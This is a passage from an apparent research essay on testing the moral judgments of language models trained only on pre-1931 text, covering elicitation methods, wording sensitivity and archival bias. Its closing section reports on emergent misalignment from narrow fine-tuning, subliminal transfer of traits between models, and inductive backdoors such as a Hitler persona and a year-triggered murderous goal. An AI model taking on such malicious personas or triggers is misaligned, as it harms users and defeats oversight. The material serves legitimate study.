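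Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, start from an experiment in which people between 2011 and 2018 gave the first words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 English words. If *T* is the number of responses to a word, of which *M* are moral terms, *P* of them positive and *N* negative, then

moral relevance = *M* / *T*

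moral polarity = (*P* − *N*) / 2*T* + 1/2.

Suppose "smoking" gets 100 responses, including 5 positive moral terms and 25 negative ones. Its relevance is 0.30 and its polarity is 0.40, where 0.5 is neutral.

The experiment can't be run on people from the 1850s, so Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the scores from text. The network used data on which words appear next to each other and on how BERT, a modern language model, represents each word in context. They trained it on text from the 2000s, then applied it to more than 20,000 concepts in American English from every decade back to the 1850s. On words held back from training, its estimates correlated with the experimental scores at 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity.

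That check covers only the present. Ramezani and colleagues also tested whether the scores for past periods fit known history. Diseases and political leaders scored as more morally charged than random words and names. Countries and groups scored as more charged and more negative in wartime than in peacetime, though these differences were small. The moral relevance of "Axis" rose sharply in the 1940s. These results are reasonable signs that the method detects when a subject becomes morally charged, but they don't show that it gets the moral views of 1850 right. The network learned how text relates to moral feeling from modern people, and the method relies on that relation having been the same in 1850.

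### Could these scores replace missing polls?

A test on a 1913 model needs an era baseline, such as the 43% of voters who supported women's suffrage in the state referendums. Neither method produces such a figure, because both score concepts rather than positions on them. "Suffrage" could score as highly charged in 1910 because supporters and opponents both wrote about it in moral terms. Its polarity is also an average over all the writers who used the word, so a public divided between strong supporters and strong opponents could get the same score as one that hardly cared.

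The scores might still become useful if researchers calibrated them by measuring the polarity of "woman suffrage" in each state's newspapers in the year before its referendum and comparing it with the vote. If the two moved together across the states, the scores might give a rough estimate of opinion on a related question that never came to a vote. If they didn't, counting explicit statements for and against would be better, although it takes more work.

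Without calibration, the scores can still help with the narrower problem of checking whether a model is repeating its sources. If a concept's polarity had been rising for thirty years before the cutoff, a model that favours the reform may only be continuing the trend in its text. Researchers would have to calculate the scores from the model's own training collection, and preferably replace BERT and the modern word associations with period material. The scores would describe what was in print rather than what the public thought, which suits this check because the model learned from print.

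## Does a poor answer show poor judgment or a poor way of asking?

Suppose TypewriterLM, asked many times, mostly answers that women should not have the vote. It may have failed to extend what it had learned about fairness, but it may also be too weak to follow the question, or the prompt may have produced a hostile editorial when another would have produced something more thoughtful. Weakness or bad prompting could explain almost any disappointing answer from a model this small, so researchers have to rule out both before attributing the answer to poor judgment.

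### How weak the models are

Luo and colleagues gave several era-restricted models two standard multiple-choice tests. ARC has an easy set and a harder set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks which of four continuations makes sense. Guessing scores about 25% on both. For comparison, they tested GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. The last two columns show scores on HellaSwag questions about fairly timeless topics, first in modern prose and then in older prose.

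| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Timeless topics | Same, in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34B | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% | not tested | not tested |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22B | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-1900, base | 3.29B | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 7.24B | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
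| talkie, base | 13B | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55B | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

On the harder science questions, the three smallest models do no better than guessing, and TypewriterLM does barely better. Talkie scores slightly higher than GPT-2 XL, but it has more than eight times as many parameters.

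Part of the weakness comes from the way the tests are written. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the timeless questions in older prose, so that "baking cookies" could become baking biscuits at the hearth. On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's gap to GPT-2 XL shrank from 12 points to about 1, and Talkie's gap to Qwen3-4B shrank from 15 points to less than 2. Most of the narrowing came from the modern models getting worse, so period wording doesn't make a weak model perform well. Still, a moral question in modern prose will probably make an era-restricted model look less capable than it is.

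Talkie's modern twin is a fairer comparison. When Levine and colleagues removed anachronistic questions, the twin's lead over Talkie only halved, but that lead is mainly on tests of knowledge. This is somewhat encouraging, since many moral questions need little specialized knowledge.

Following an argument is harder. The closest thing to a measure of it is the Python test, in which the models trained on old text managed only one-line programs and small edits, even though Levine and colleagues allowed 100 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. The models are improving slowly with size. The argument from taxation for women's votes has about three steps, so a model could fail to follow it without having any particular view of women. The test's scoring rule wouldn't work for yes-or-no moral questions, because a model answering at random would be right in about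 50 of 100 attempts and so would pass, whereas a correct program is hard to write by luck.

The conversational versions also have trouble following instructions. Luo and colleagues tested them on 263 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Under strict marking, talkie followed 22.6% of the instructions and GPT-1900 followed 15.4%. If a researcher asks for a one-word verdict and then a reason, a muddled reply may show only that the model can't keep to a format.

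### Base model or conversational model?

A base model's answer depends on who the prompt suggests is speaking. A conversational model's voice is more consistent, but modern AI helped shape talkie's.

*Chronologic* tested both versions of talkie on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. Each question came with a note on the supposed source of the answer, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. One scoring method checked whether the model gave the real period answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. In the other, the model wrote its own answer and a modern AI judged it.

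| Version of talkie | Scoring | Filling gaps in a text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Probabilities | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Conversational | Probabilities | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Base | Written answers | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Conversational | Written answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |

The two kinds of scoring use different scales, so small differences between them mean little. But the base model picked out the right missing text about 40% of the time and could almost never write an acceptable version itself. Judging it only by its written answers would have badly underestimated it. Post-training made talkie much better at writing for a given context, yet its probability-based knowledge score fell from 44.0 to 25.1. Perhaps post-training shifted its probabilities toward chattier answers than an encyclopedia gives.

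For a moral test, the base model's probabilities are therefore better evidence of what it learned from the old text, and the conversational model is more useful for getting reasons. Because the base model can write in many voices, a researcher can also ask it the same question after openings that attribute the answer to a judge, a mill worker, a clergyman or a suffragist. If the model opposes votes for women even when answering as the suffragist, it has probably not understood the setting, and its opposition as the judge is weaker evidence of what it learned.

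Comparing the probabilities of answers can also mislead. Several modern models scored below chance in *Chronologic* because the genuine answers were long and written in an old-fashioned style, which made them improbable. Two moral answers should therefore match in length and style and differ only in the verdict. Even then, a model may give "wrong" a higher probability than "right" whatever the subject. Suppose the difference is 2 bits after a sentence about a married woman taking a job, and 1.5 bits after a sentence that says only "The practice is" (invented figures). Then only 0.5 bits of the difference are due to the woman taking a job.

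A model may also recognize a good reason that it couldn't have written. In *Chronologic*, modern reasoning models chose between the real answer and one of their own failed attempts, and they rejected their own attempt 71% to 84% of the time. Era-restricted models are much weaker and may not share this ability, but this would be easy to test by having them choose between a sound reason and a silly one.

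### Drawing out judgments without labels

Some of the best evidence that asking badly can hide moral knowledge comes from Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They worked with the base versions of four modern models and a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced. The method starts with a large set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and marks a few of them true or false at random. It then adds and revises labels one at a time, looking for the set with the highest

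score = Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions.

A set of labels scores well if the model assigns each label a high probability given the others. No human specifies which labels are correct.

For all four models, the resulting labels agreed with human labels on at least 81% of 2,024 everyday moral claims. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than chance when Alizadeh and colleagues simply asked it. On a second benchmark, the same model rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense cases, but only from 52% to 60% on comparing how pleasant two outcomes were. The second benchmark dates from 2021, before these models existed, so they may have seen some of its answers in training.

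The method could run on the base version of talkie or TypewriterLM without any modern verdicts. Modern values could still enter through the claims, some of which come from internet forums, and through the scoring, since Alizadeh and colleagues measured success by agreement with present-day crowd workers. A researcher could instead take claims from sermons, etiquette books and court reports, and check the labels only on matters the era had settled. TypewriterLM's context window is limited to 8,192 tokens, enough for about 160 labelled claims of 50 tokens each.

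A more serious problem is that the method finds whatever distinction stands out most to the model, which may not be the moral one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing because nothing suggested this rule to the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added a distracting feature to a set of mathematics problems. When the feature was sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Differences in punctuation or tense did much less harm.

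For a 1913 model, the distracting feature might be whether something is lawful or respectable. The set of claims should therefore include cases where writers of the period distinguished being lawful or respectable from being right, such as a landlord who lawfully turns a sick widow out of her cottage in winter. If the method labels this acceptable, it is probably detecting whether the act is lawful rather than whether it is right.

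The wording of claims about rights needs similar care. Alizadeh and colleagues tested 8,094 statements that particular groups have particular rights. Direct questions to the base models produced errors in 12.0% of cases, compared with 4.1% for the coherence method. But in 1913 women did not have the right to vote in most of the world, so if a historical model marks "women have the right to vote" as false, its answer could be an accurate description of the law. Changing "have" to "should have" reduced errors for all the modern models, and the change is essential for a historical one.

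The choice of claims could also decide the result. The most coherent label for women's suffrage may be yes if most of the claims concern fair dealing between taxpayers and governments, but no if most concern a wife's duties. The researcher should run both sets. If the model's answer changes between them, it has learned enough to support either conclusion, which a single direct question would not reveal.

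### How much the wording decides

Even strong models change their moral verdicts when the same dilemma is put to them differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four modern models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It then changed either how the story was presented or the instructions for judging it.

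| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive cue, such as the narrator's friends taking a side | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explains itself before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions to judge at all | 55.0% |

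When the models had to give a verdict first, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the story, this fell to 9.2%, and they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. Longer reasoning didn't prevent such shifts, as four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

In the published evidence on talkie, the sentence-completion prompts always had the model give a verdict before a reason. Some of the twelve verdicts might have been different if the reason had come first.

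Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found a cheap warning sign. Verdicts that varied when they repeated a question were much more likely to change when they reworded it. They measured the variation by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of yes answers. It is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when they split evenly. If 24 of 25 answers agree, it is 0.24. The invented result for TypewriterLM on women's suffrage, 15 answers out of 25, gives 0.97, so nobody should expect that stance to survive a change of wording.

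This method is among the safest for an era-restricted model because it compares the model's answers only with each other and needs no answer key. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini write the altered stories, but doing the same for a historical test could introduce modern phrases. A program could reject any version containing a word absent from the model's training text, and a historian could check the rest.

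A change in the facts, unlike a change in wording, should sometimes alter the verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that some modern models answered the basic cases differently from people, yet their answers shifted much as people's did when the circumstances changed. A 1913 model could likewise reflect the opinions of its time and still respond sensibly to a morally relevant detail. Testing separately for these shifts would reveal some judgment that a count of verdicts misses.

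### Looking at reasons

Most researchers nonetheless count verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and 15% checked whether a verdict was at least reasonable. None tested whether a model's verdict was based on the reasons it gave.

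Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model behaves like a reasonable person, who reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. For an era-restricted model, an acceptable range set today would bring today's values back into the test. Testing whether the model treats similar cases alike is much safer. The allowance for understandable mistakes is especially useful, because a 1913 model may go wrong because it lacks facts that nobody yet had.

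A researcher can also test whether a model's answer depends on the reason it gives, without deciding whether the reason is a good one. Opponents of women's suffrage often argued that women could not defend the country by force. If TypewriterLM gives this reason, the researcher could ask whether a lame man or a man of eighty should keep his vote. If it answers that both should, and offers no further reason, its first answer probably did not depend on the ability to fight. The contradiction would be evidence of poor judgment, provided the model can follow the questions.

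Snoswell and colleagues also complain that nearly all these tests point out the morally important facts in advance, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. The question "Should women have the vote?" does this. A harder test would describe a town meeting at length, mention in passing that the widows who paid for the new bridge had to wait outside, and ask what was wrong with the meeting. Today's era-restricted models would probably fail it, and it would be hard to say why, so this test should wait for stronger models.

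### A procedure for separating the failures

The researcher should first test whether the model understands the question. They might write a short passage in which a bill gives the vote to widows who pay rates and Mrs Hale is such a widow, then ask whether she could vote under the bill. The correct answer should be no for half of the passages, so that a model that always answers yes scores only 50%. A model that guesses gets 15 or more out of 20 right about 2% of the time. An even simpler check for base models is to attach answers to the wrong sentences and see whether the answers become less probable. When Yakura and colleagues did this with talkie's base model, the average penalty per token rose from 4.6 to 5.4. If the swap makes no difference, the model's answers don't depend on the question.

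The next step is to try questions that the era had settled, in the same format as the disputed one. Some should describe wrongs and others harmless acts, because otherwise a model that condemns everything would score well. The researcher can try conversation, probabilities, worked examples and the coherence method, keep whichever does best, and fix that choice before asking about women's suffrage. Adjusting the prompt until the model condemns robbing the blind adds nothing that people in 1913 would have disputed. If the researcher instead adjusted it until the model supported suffrage, that answer would come from the researcher.

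Settled questions can be too easy, though, because the training text repeats their answers so often. The test also needs arguments that are as long as the disputed one but on dull subjects. For example, everyone who pays a cricket club's subscription ought to have a say in how the club spends it, and Mr Dodd pays the subscription, so he ought to have a say. If the model follows this argument for Mr Dodd but not for women taxpayers, the argument's length doesn't explain the failure.

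The next step is to vary the question's wording, perhaps using ten versions with 25 answers each. Even if wording made no difference, the share of yes answers would vary by chance between versions, with a standard deviation of up to about 0.10. A standard deviation of 0.25 would mean that the model has no stable stance.

Finally, the researcher would repeat the tests on larger models trained on the same text. If comprehension and support for suffrage rise together, the small model's answer probably reflected its limited ability. If comprehension improves but the models still oppose suffrage, the values in the text are the better explanation. Opposition might also grow with size, because a larger model may reproduce the opinions of 1913 more faithfully.

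| Comprehension and settled questions | Disputed question | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails however the researcher asks, and larger models do better | Answers vary widely | Too weak to follow the question |
| The model passes with some methods and fails with others | The stance depends on the method | A poor way of asking |
| The model passes, including the long arguments | The same poor answer in most wordings and at larger sizes | Poor judgment |

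The last diagnosis is always provisional, because somebody may yet find a better way of asking.

The models would have to span a wide range of sizes for the comparison to be informative. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 configurations of modern models, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, with human preferences in moral dilemmas. The distance from those preferences was proportional to size^−0.10, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by only about a fifth. Size explained about half of the variation. Small models differed a great deal from one another, so it would be sensible to train several at each of the smaller sizes to avoid mistaking one odd result for a trend. Levine and colleagues tested models of several sizes for their Python experiment, but they have released talkie only at 13 billion parameters, so outside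 researchers can't yet use it to make this comparison across sizes.

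## Whose moral views does the surviving text record?

Few people in any past period wrote text that ended up in a training set. A model may therefore understand a moral question and still reflect the opinions of only a small part of its society. Researchers need to know whose writing the model learned from before they compare its moral views with those of the era.

### From people to training text

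In Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, the social psychologist Michael Varnum notes that even in past societies that had writing, few people could write, and fewer still wrote anything that survives. By 1913 most adults in Britain and the United States could read, but publishing a book still usually took money, spare time or connections.

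Libraries then kept only some books. Harvard's library, which supplies 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, holds what its librarians, professors and donors thought worth having. Its books in the training text come from *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a 242-billion-token collection. Luo and colleagues used about 53 billion of those tokens, leaving out later books and poor transcriptions.

Digitization narrows the selection further. In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, Riddell and Bassett (2020) used complete bibliographies to search four large digital collections for every novel first published in the British Isles in 1836 and 1838. Novels by men and novels in several volumes were distinctly more likely to have a digital copy. Riddell and Bassett expect similar patterns in neighbouring decades and in other genres, including non-fiction.

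Even a mild preference adds up if it recurs at every stage. Suppose women wrote 30% of the pamphlets on some question, and that publishers, libraries, scanning projects and quality filters each let through women's work only 80% as often as men's (invented figures). The women's share of the final text would be

0.30 × 0.8⁴ / (0.30 × 0.8⁴ + 0.70) ≈ 0.15,

or half of what they wrote.

Pamphlets are scarce in TypewriterLM's text, partly because cheap printing is hard to transcribe. Luo and colleagues added two collections of pamphlets and tracts, but together they make up fewer than half a million of the 54 billion tokens. One ends in 1740 and the other comes from the American Revolution, so neither includes anything from the campaign for women's votes.

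### Who talkie claims to be

In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking 70 separate instances of talkie for their profession, age and place of residence. The answers overwhelmingly described men, and a surprising number gave London as the place of residence. The professions, which included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (a person who sets type for a printer), closely match those of the well-off, literate people who published in English in the nineteenth century.

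This is informative about talkie's usual voice, but it doesn't show that talkie has a gentleman's opinions. Breen tested the conversational version, and the etiquette manuals used in post-training probably made it more genteel than the base model. Breen's later *Talkie Persona Library* records how talkie answers "Who are you?" when individual parts of the network are turned up or down. It treats a surprising answer as a lead to follow up, not as proof of a stable identity.

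A researcher could check whether talkie's voice affects its answers by asking whether workers may strike, and then asking the same instance for its profession. If instances that say they are gentlemen condemn strikes and those that say they are typesetters defend them, the overall result depends heavily on which voice talkie adopts.

### How the selection distorts a moral test

Because TypewriterLM's training text is concentrated between 1800 and 1900, its answers may mostly reflect decades well before its cutoff. Even its everyday vocabulary seems to come from several periods. Luo and colleagues asked the model to define nine words whose meanings changed with industrialization. It described a train as carriages drawn by a locomotive, but a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle, and it defined "matches" as the act of matching, without mentioning the kind that light a fire. Luo and colleagues warn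 that a different prompt might bring out other meanings. The model's use of words such as "rights" and "race" could also mix meanings from different periods.

The wording of a prompt can also affect which period a model's answer reflects. Breen found that a mid-Victorian prompt led talkie to write rhyming verse like Tennyson's, while a more modern prompt produced something closer to the 1920s. A researcher who asks in stately prose whether a married woman may take a job could therefore get an opinion from the 1860s and conclude that the model's views are older than those of 1930. Asking the question in the style of an 1865 book and again in the style of a 1925 newspaper would show how much the wording changes the answer.

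Prolific reformers can cause the opposite error. People who want a change have to argue for it, while people who are content with things as they are may never write about them. Suppose 43% of the public favours votes for women, as in the state referendums, and each supporter publishes three times as much on the subject as each opponent (an invented ratio). The share of the text in favour would be

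(0.43 × 3) / (0.43 × 3 + 0.57) ≈ 0.69.

A model that only reproduced this balance would score about 0.5 on the scale used earlier for women's suffrage, so it would look well ahead of its era without exercising any judgment. Campaigners for reforms that were later abandoned, such as Prohibition and compulsory sterilization, also wrote a great deal, so subtracting the model's lead on those reforms from its lead on lasting ones should remove some of this error.

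That subtraction won't help if later generations kept more writing by the reformers who won than by their opponents. Evans describes a "shadow of the future" on old data, because what people store depends on what they care about. Later generations who admired the suffragists had good reason to reprint and digitize their writings, and less reason to preserve their opponents' leaflets. A model's training data from 1913 would then make the suffragists look more prominent than they were. A date filter can't catch this kind of temporal leakage, because every document comes from before the cutoff.

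Evans thinks leakage can be low enough for interesting experiments, but moral questions are probably more exposed to it than forecasting or invention, because people preserve texts partly out of moral approval. Researchers could estimate the effect by adapting Riddell and Bassett's method. They would list the pamphlets that suffrage and anti-suffrage societies advertised before 1914, then compare how many from each side are in the training text.

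The text may hardly include the views of the people a moral question concerns most. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that TypewriterLM's training text centres on the United States and Britain, with no historical records from other English-speaking regions and no sources in other languages. If a researcher asks the model whether Britain should govern India, its answer has to be based mainly on what British and American authors wrote about Indians.

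*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found a related problem in modern models. Four models from different organizations misrepresented the world's writing systems in the same way, although each organization had assembled its own training text. The paper attributes this to the written record, where many descriptions of minority scripts come from outsiders who catalogued them.

This gap is especially serious if Anderson is right that resistance by enslaved people was direct evidence against slavery. A model trained mostly on books by slaveholders and their visitors would learn the claim that enslaved people were contented, but its training text would contain much less of the evidence against that claim. Newspapers carried some of that evidence, such as owners' advertisements for people who had escaped, but TypewriterLM's collection has almost no newspapers. Telling the model to answer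 as an enslaved person or a mill worker doesn't fix this, because it may only imitate how a wealthier author imagined such a person.

### Can a model stand in for a past population?

In a 2024 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Varnum, Nicolas Baumard, Mohammad Atari and Kurt Gray argued for using historical models to study past populations. They proposed giving the models the surveys and experiments that psychologists now give to living people. Varnum told *Scientific American* that researchers currently have to infer past attitudes from indirect evidence, such as divorce records, crime figures and the language of books.

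Part of the case is that modern models already simulate modern people fairly well. Varnum cites a study that repeated 70 large survey experiments with simulated participants and got results that correlated at about 0.9 with the real ones. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and James Evans, 2024) used a language model to reconstruct public opinion in 2019 and examine how far existing political discourse foreshadowed the polarization over COVID-19.

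A model's training text also seems to shape its psychology. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues compared language models with people around the world on psychological tests. The models most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and the resemblance declined steeply for populations less like these (r = −0.70). Varnum infers that a model trained on other text would capture something of the culture that produced that text.

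The same finding can be used against the proposal. Modern training data includes writing from many societies, but the models resemble the societies that probably wrote most of it. A model trained on text from 1800 would presumably resemble the people who wrote most of that text. Varnum concedes that the data will be skewed towards educated elites and calls this a "really vexing challenge". Baumard notes in Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?* that only some people could afford books, so such research studies "a fraction of humanity".

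There is also much less to check a historical model against. The 0.9 correlation was measured against real participants' answers, but nobody can survey the people of 1800. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the right level of support. If every simulated figure were 20 percentage points too high, the correlation would be unchanged, but an era baseline of 43% would come out as 63%.

Göttlich and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about historical models, report a broader objection from the researcher Ahmad. Ahmad argues that past and present inequalities shape which archives survive, which ones institutions digitize, which languages dominate and who has the computing power, so the models risk reproducing colonial hierarchies. Yakura and colleagues conclude that such a model is better understood as an extension of what people wrote and preserved than as a representation of what "people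 in 1930" believed.

These objections seem to rule out inferring public opinion directly from a model. They matter less for a test of moral generalization, which doesn't require the model to represent the public. For that test, researchers need to know what the model could have copied, so the balance of opinion in its training text matters as much as votes or polls. In the invented example above, a model that favours suffrage in 69% of its answers shows more support than the voters did but the same level as its sources, so copying explains the result. If it favoured suffrage in 85% of its answers, copying the overall balance would not be enough to explain the result.

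### What could correct the bias

The simplest remedy is to change how often each kind of text appears in training, which is feasible for dates. Suppose 15% of TypewriterLM's text came from 1900 to 1913 (an invented figure). To make those years half of the 140 billion training tokens, Luo and colleagues would have to train on that text almost nine times, compared with the 2.59 passes they made over the whole collection. That much repetition may be tolerable.

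Reweighting by genre is much harder because some genres are small. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, contain speech by defendants and witnesses, many of them poor, but supply only 38.5 million tokens. Raising their share of training from 0.07% to 5% would mean repeating them about 180 times, and the model would probably memorize them. Luo and colleagues say they haven't systematically studied how the mixture of sources affects the model.

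Breen suggests using court records in post-training instead, which needs far less text. The model would then get its conversational habits from witnesses and the accused rather than from etiquette manuals. Comparing its answers to moral questions with those of the version trained on manuals would be easy and useful. But people in court were answering questions about thefts and assaults, often with a great deal at stake, and rarely had reason to say what they thought of colonial rule.

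Varnum proposes adjusting the model or weighting its answers according to what psychologists now know about social class. This is risky for a moral test because it assumes that class differences worked the same way in the past, and it brings present-day information back in. Weighting also can't recover opinions that are missing from the text. If the model has learned about farm labourers mostly from landowners, giving its "labourer" answers more weight only amplifies the landowners' view of labourers.

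New sources would help more. Breen lists letters, account books, parish records and probate inventories (lists of what people owned when they died) as sources that are abundant for ordinary people. Letters are the most promising for moral questions because they can contain people's opinions, which inventories don't. Many letters are handwritten, though, and modern AI can introduce errors when it transcribes them. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o on Russian manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, in which 59% of the errors involved inserting characters that didn't belong to the period.

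Newspapers are easier to obtain, and talkie's text already includes them, but the choice of newspapers matters a lot. The same survey mentions a proposal to digitize Black newspapers as a connected international network instead of one title at a time. On segregation, those papers would supply arguments from the people it harmed.

Adding other languages could widen the range of views, which is partly why Levine and colleagues call it a high priority. But a new language doesn't necessarily add the views of another social class. Classical Chinese, the language of Lüshi-1840, was mainly the written language of scholars and officials. For minority scripts, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* recommends adding descriptions in their speakers' own voices, not just more languages, and warns that this work is laborious and can't be automated.

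Checking a model against outside evidence can show how large the bias is, though it doesn't remove it. Petitions are useful because women signed them before they could vote, and so did men too poor to qualify for the vote. But the number of signatures depends on how hard the organizers worked, and nobody counted the people who refused to sign. Rival petitions from the same town would be more informative than a single petition. Referendums and early polls also have gaps. Gallup's early samples were meant to represent voters, so they included too few women and very few Black Southerners.

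Where no outside evidence exists, researchers could still test whether leaving out a group changes the result. They could train two small models on the same collection, with Black newspapers added for one and an equal amount of other newspaper text added for the other, and ask both about segregation. A large difference between their answers would mean that a larger model's stance on segregation depends heavily on whose newspapers its builders included.

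## Would a result carry over to today's AI systems?

Suppose a researcher finds that a 1913 model comes closer to later opinion on votes for women when it gives its reasons before its verdict. AI companies could use this only if their own models generalize in a similar way, and those models are far larger, learn from different text and go through much more post-training. The most direct evidence that era-restricted and modern models generalize alike comes from emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, two surprising effects that researchers first found in modern models. In October 2026, researchers reported reproducing both in talkie.

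### Bad behaviour that spreads

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as misaligned behaviour in unrelated contexts caused by fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. The standard example is GPT-4o, which praised Nazis after training on insecure code. The change is usually partial. Evans explains in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that a model asked the same question repeatedly will give some malicious answers and some helpful ones.

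Evans also offers a tentative explanation of why the behaviour spreads. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and post-training then focuses it on one character, the helpful assistant. If new examples show that assistant secretly harming a user, the model could learn either a single exception to the assistant's usual behaviour or a different, malicious character. The pretraining text contains many generally malicious people but hardly anyone who is scrupulous about everything except Python code, so the malicious character is easier to learn.

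This may explain why, according to the researchers, emergent misalignment in talkie required fine-tuning examples suited to its period. Insecure Python code would be a poor choice, because a model trained on pre-1931 text can't recognize the flaw or see that hiding it from the user is a betrayal. Evans says that weaker modern models also misbehaved much less after training on insecure code, perhaps because they didn't grasp what was wrong with it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that insecure code also failed to produce the effect in a modern model that didn't specialize in programming, and used harmful advice in ordinary prose instead. That kind of data produced the effect in several families of models, including one model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so talkie is easily large enough.

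Whether the talkie result is strong evidence about today's systems depends on how often the model misbehaved and how far the misbehaviour spread. The best evidence would be talkie and its modern twin misbehaving at similar rates after equivalent training. Some critics of the modern experiments think it is an exaggeration to call misbehaviour "broad" when a model trained on bad medical advice goes on to give bad financial advice, since both are advice. A model that went from recommending quack remedies to defending cruelty to prisoners would be more convincing evidence of broad misbehaviour.

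If Evans's explanation is right, researchers could also use emergent misalignment to find out what a model represents as wrong without asking it. They might fine-tune one copy of talkie on examples in which the assistant cheats customers, and another on examples in which it advises employers to dismiss any woman who marries, as many did in 1930. If only the copy trained on cheating began to misbehave in unrelated contexts, talkie probably represents cheating as a vice and the dismissals as ordinary business. Talkie's modern twin, fine-tuned the same way, would be the control, since both datasets should make it misbehave.

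### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans, compares the numbers to a fingerprint of the model that wrote them. Changing the teacher's preference slightly changes the numbers it writes, and training the student on those numbers partly recreates the preference.

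We would learn less about moral generalization from finding this effect in talkie. *Subliminal Learning* reports a theoretical result and experiments on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, which together suggest that the effect is a general property of neural networks. We would therefore expect talkie to show it whatever text it was trained on.

Claude's values could have leaked into talkie during post-training. Cloud and colleagues found that the hidden transfer of traits from a teacher model to a student depends on the two having similar base models. Claude and talkie don't, so their conversations probably didn't pass on Claude's values in this way, but they could have done so through wording and emphasis. Evans told 80,000 Hours about work at Google DeepMind in which one Gemini model passed on to another a bad habit of refusing to accept that the year was 2026. This happened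 even though the company had trained the two models separately and the researchers had filtered out examples of the habit.

### Old bird names and old opinions

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, which Evans and his colleagues found by accident. They fine-tuned modern models on about 200 exchanges in which a user asks for the name of a bird and the model gives one that was common in the nineteenth century but is no longer used. Some of the models then answered other questions as if they were living in that century. They might name the electric telegraph as a recent invention, and might also express the period's views about women. The effect isn't reliable, and Evans doesn't know why some models show it and others don't.

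Something similar may have happened to talkie, whose post-training on etiquette manuals seems to have moved the date it treats as the present back to around 1860. If so, a small amount of old-fashioned text changed the apparent era of both an old model and a modern one. The bird names are more striking because, unlike etiquette manuals, they contain no opinions about how anyone should behave. They suggest that post-training examples without moral content can still change a model's moral views. The value-neutral examples in *ProgressGym*, for instance, could have pulled all its models towards the present because they were written in a modern style.

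In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts that together fit only Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views, which were not in the training data. They also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. Telling a modern model that it is 1913 may therefore change its character as well as what knowledge it reveals.

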